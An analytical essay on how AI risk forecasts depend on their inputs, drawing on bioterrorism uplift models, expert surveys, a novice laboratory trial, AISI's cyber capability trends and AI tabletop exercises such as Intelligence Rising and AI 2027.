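In an invented country, 2,000 people know how to carry out a certain kind of attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding at it in any year. The yearly risk is therefore about 0.2%. An AI system that teaches the necessary skills would raise the number of capable people fivefold, to 10,000, but safeguards stop 75% of the extra 8,000. That leaves 4,000 capable people and a risk of 0.4%. As a formula,

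risk = *r* × [1 + (*u* − 1)(1 − *s*)],

where *r* is the risk without AI, *u* is the factor by which unrestricted AI multiplies the number of capable people, and *s* is the share of the extra people that safeguards stop.

Suppose the government will pay for stronger safeguards if the risk exceeds 0.5%. Its decision changes if *u* is above 7, if safeguards stop less than 62.5% of the extra people, or if the risk without AI is above 0.25%. These thresholds are the inputs' switching values. The share that safeguards stop is the closest to its switching value, since an error of a sixth is enough to change the decision. The risk without AI would have to be wrong by a quarter, but no test of an AI system can measure it. Each switching value also depends on the other inputs. For example, if safeguards stop 90% of the extra people, the switching value of *u* rises from 7 to 16.

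The formula assumes that people who learn from AI are as likely to attack as those who already had the skills. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) drops this assumption in a six-input model of the yearly chance that one person or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. The central estimate is 0.15% without AI's help and about 1.0% if AI gives substantial help with both laboratory work and planning and nobody adds safeguards. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because in the model most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists.

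Righetti's 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Much of the uncertainty is about how many trained biologists would want to do this, so better tests of AI would narrow the ranges only a little. Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They made these estimates while reviewing Righetti's report, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

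### A capability that arrived years early

Other forecasters ask experts to estimate the risk directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

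In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The panel also estimated the risk in 13 scenarios in which AI had a particular capability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, according to a summary of the study, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

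The headline estimate of 0.3% depends on when the experts expected the capability, but the conditional estimate of 1.5% does not. For a single forecaster,

headline risk = *p* × (risk with the capability) + (1 − *p*) × (risk without it),

where *p* is the chance that AI will have the capability in time. A forecaster who gives *p* as 10% and the risk with the capability as 1.5% needs a risk of about 0.17% without it to arrive at 0.3%. On learning that AI already has the capability, the same forecaster should replace 10% with 100%, and the headline becomes 1.5%. The mistake about the date was entirely in *p*. (Group medians don't have to obey this formula, so it can't recover what the panel thought *p* was.)

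The conditional estimate of 1.5% may also be wrong for a different reason. Experts who imagined AI passing the test probably also imagined it being very helpful in a laboratory. If AI can pass without being much help, the estimate is too high. A later survey by the same institute suggests that forecasters had such doubts, or had not taken in the news. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people after the o3 result was public, and their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The two surveys used different panels. The later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but this should have raised the estimate, if anything.

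The individual answers also varied widely. A quarter of the 77 respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference, while the supposed effect of the AI capability was only fivefold.

In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the best models also stayed proprietary, AI companies protected their models against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By that estimate, these safeguards would remove about 89% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. If they removed only half of it, the risk would be about 0.8%. An official who quotes the 0.4% figure is assuming that all three safeguards are in place.

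### How much AI helps a novice

The best-measured input is how much AI helps people with no laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

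With only nine successes, the trial can't distinguish between AI that helps a good deal and AI that slightly hinders. The researchers chose the number of participants by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which were far too high. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. A forecaster who assumed that the sequence needs three tasks and cubed the interval for a typical task would get a range of 0.4 to 18, which greatly exaggerates the uncertainty.

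How much these values change a risk estimate depends on how much of the risk comes from novices. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of people without it did. The panel's median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold improvement in novices' success slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. This is roughly what would happen if a third of the original risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed fixed. The same calculation gives a risk of 1.2% if half of the novices succeed, close to the panel's median of 1.3%.

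| Factor by which AI multiplies success | Risk if all of it depends on novices | Risk if a third of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end) | 0.22% | 0.27% |
| 1 (no effect) | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 1.42 (estimate) | 0.43% | 0.34% |
| 2.62 (high end) | 0.79% | 0.46% |

If a government's threshold were 0.5%, as in the invented country, the trial would not settle the decision in the middle column. In the right-hand column, every value in the interval would fall below the threshold. Learning what share of the risk comes from novices could therefore be as useful as running a larger trial.

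A forecaster could also use a quite different measurement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on tasks done at a computer, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval starts just above where the laboratory interval ends. The same calculation with 4.16 gives a risk of 1.25% or 0.62%. Both measurements could be right, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. But a risk model with a single input called "AI's help" will produce very different estimates depending on which measurement its author uses.

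Experts forecast the laboratory result badly. The panel's median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but Parry and colleagues found that their order was robust. The virologists' figures imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.33, almost exactly what the statistical model later estimated for the core sequence, so their error was mostly about how hard the work is for a beginner. That error matters much more in a model that counts capable people than in one that only multiplies an existing risk.

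### A measurement that is out of date

The models in the trial included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's authors. The results were published in February 2026, six months after the last session. They therefore apply to the summer of 2025, and a forecast made now needs the value for current models.

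*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a reason to think that this value is higher. The team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that 2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that they coped worse with badly written questions than 2026 models do.

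They also corrected the count of people in the AI group who got right a step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had gone on to use an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those finished the task. The correction raises the success rate among people who reached the hands-on stage with a sound plan from 21% to 41%. Lack of hands-on skill may therefore have been a smaller obstacle than it looked, and bad advice, which better models can remove, may have been a larger one.

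This is still a prediction, because nobody has reported running the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 153-person trial for laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, repeating the trial with current models would still miss part of the risk.

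Of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues' second survey, 26 responded to the trial by lowering their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Lowering an estimate that rested on too much faith in the models of 2025 is reasonable. But a forecast of 7% for 2026 assumes that a year of progress makes almost no difference in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues' findings count against that. The second-round answers were also much closer together, partly because participants had seen one another's forecasts, so the narrower range shouldn't make anyone much more confident.

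METR's post proposes running such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, comparable to a leading biology benchmark, but took four people more than a year. According to the post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. For example, participants may be slow to learn to use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

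### Cyber trends that didn't last

Tests of AI's ability to attack computers need no laboratory, so researchers can run them more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, estimates the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, a figure the UK government published when it announced the institute's first report on trends. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months. AISI published the new estimate in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

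Over two years, doubling every 8 months multiplies the task length by 8, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 34. Starting from AISI's estimate of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a planner would expect tasks of about two hours after two years under the first trend and about nine hours under the second. Both forecasts would have been too low. Less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, but enough to make the two-hour forecast look badly wrong.

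AISI checked how much its February estimate of the doubling time depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time moved the estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check covers only models that already existed. The institute's estimate from three months earlier lay far outside that range, and so did the pace of the next two models. Forecasters can better judge how wrong the trend could be by looking at how much it has moved between editions.

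Another estimate also depends on the starting year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus got a doubling time of 9.8 months using models since 2019 and 5.7 months using those since 2024.

AISI can no longer tell how fast the best models are improving on these tasks. It limits how much text a model can process on each task, and without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what an attacker with more money could do. A later version of Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had completed before. The starting value of a cyber forecast can therefore change even when no new model is released.

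A forecaster can't estimate cyber risk from these test results alone. The simulated networks had no active defences, and AISI says its results don't show how the models would perform against real, defended systems. Defenders also use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. A doubling of task length might add little risk if they fix weaknesses as fast as attackers find them, but it might add a lot if many organisations are slow to install the fixes. The forecaster therefore needs an estimate of how quickly defenders fix weaknesses and organisations install the fixes, which the tests don't provide.

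### What the organisers of AI exercises decide in advance

A tabletop exercise is a wargame played mostly through discussion. Exercises about advanced AI need assumptions about how governments, companies and the AI itself will behave, and organisers have few past events to base them on.

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies that compete to develop AI. Players choose what to research, but the designers listed the technologies and set the prerequisites for each. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games over four years. They report that races between the teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These lessons come from the facilitators' experience of a game in which radically transformative AI is possible from the start.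 They are evidence about how people behave if they believe such AI is within reach, not about whether it is.

The AI Futures Project has also run many exercises, including about 25 before it published *AI 2027*. Those exercises helped shape the scenario, so a later exercise that starts from it and ends similarly is only weak confirmation. The later exercise also uses the scenario's numbers. In *AI 2027*, for example, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Players representing China have good reason to steal the leading American model if their share is 12%, but might prefer to build their own if it is 40%.

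The date assumed for an AI milestone determines which government responds to it. In an exercise where AI takes over coding in 2027, the current US administration makes the decisions. But a new president takes office in January 2029, before the median date Lifland gave in April 2026 for a similar milestone. Moving the date by two years could therefore change the government whose reaction the players are trying to imagine, and an organiser who keeps the same president has not really tested the later date.

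The size of a country's lead can have a switching value too. Suppose the American players want to stop for three months to check whether their AI is safe. With a six-month lead they can stop and still be ahead, but with a two-month lead they can't, and the game will probably turn into a race. Players in both games may leave convinced that they have learned something about human nature, even though the main difference between the games was the size of the lead the organisers chose.

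Rewards for unproven technology have a similar effect. In a war game for American military students, the US side had $200 billion to spend on about 75 advantages. The organisers had made the benefits of quantum computing so large that the US side spent a huge share of the money on it, and the attempt failed. People who later discussed the game disagreed about whether a quantum computer would be worth that much in a war. The players chose sensibly given the rules, but their choice doesn't show what a real government should buy.

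Sceptics argue that military games can at least use real maps and weapons, but AI is too speculative for tabletop exercises. They also point out that organisers have a lot of freedom in arranging the scenario. Supporters reply that most writing about AI discusses one issue at a time, whereas a game forces people to deal with several at once. I think both are right. A game can reveal that a safety plan depends on a rival's cooperation, which the planners may have overlooked, and this is useful even if the scenario's dates are wrong. A game is much less useful for estimating how likely the rival is to cooperate.

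Players can also come away with stronger beliefs than the game justifies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in one exercise and titled his account *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025). Such an experience may help players imagine outcomes they had overlooked. But how dangerous the AI is in the game depends partly on the goals its player gives it, which are also an input.

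### Replaying an AI exercise

Neither group appears to have published replays in which it changed only one of these inputs. Repeating a game with new players would not reveal an error in the list of technologies, because the error would affect every game. The closest to a controlled test is Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a crisis near Taiwan, but it varied the features of one AI weapon and China's intentions, not when advanced AI arrives or how computing power is divided.

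Organisers could choose which input to change by asking players what drove their decisions. In a classroom game about the war between Athens and Sparta, four of the five Athenian teams attacked Syracuse, although they knew that the real attack had ended in disaster. All four said they attacked because Persia was threatening their grain supply from the Black Sea and there was plenty of grain near Syracuse. Running the game again without the Persian threat would show whether they still attack. If most players in an AI exercise say they raced because their lead was only two months, the organisers should run it again with a six-month lead.

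A few replays would reveal only large effects. Even if the organisers of Intelligence Rising had randomly given half of their 43 games a short lead and the rest a long one, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups in how often teams reached an agreement would have been up to about 30 percentage points.
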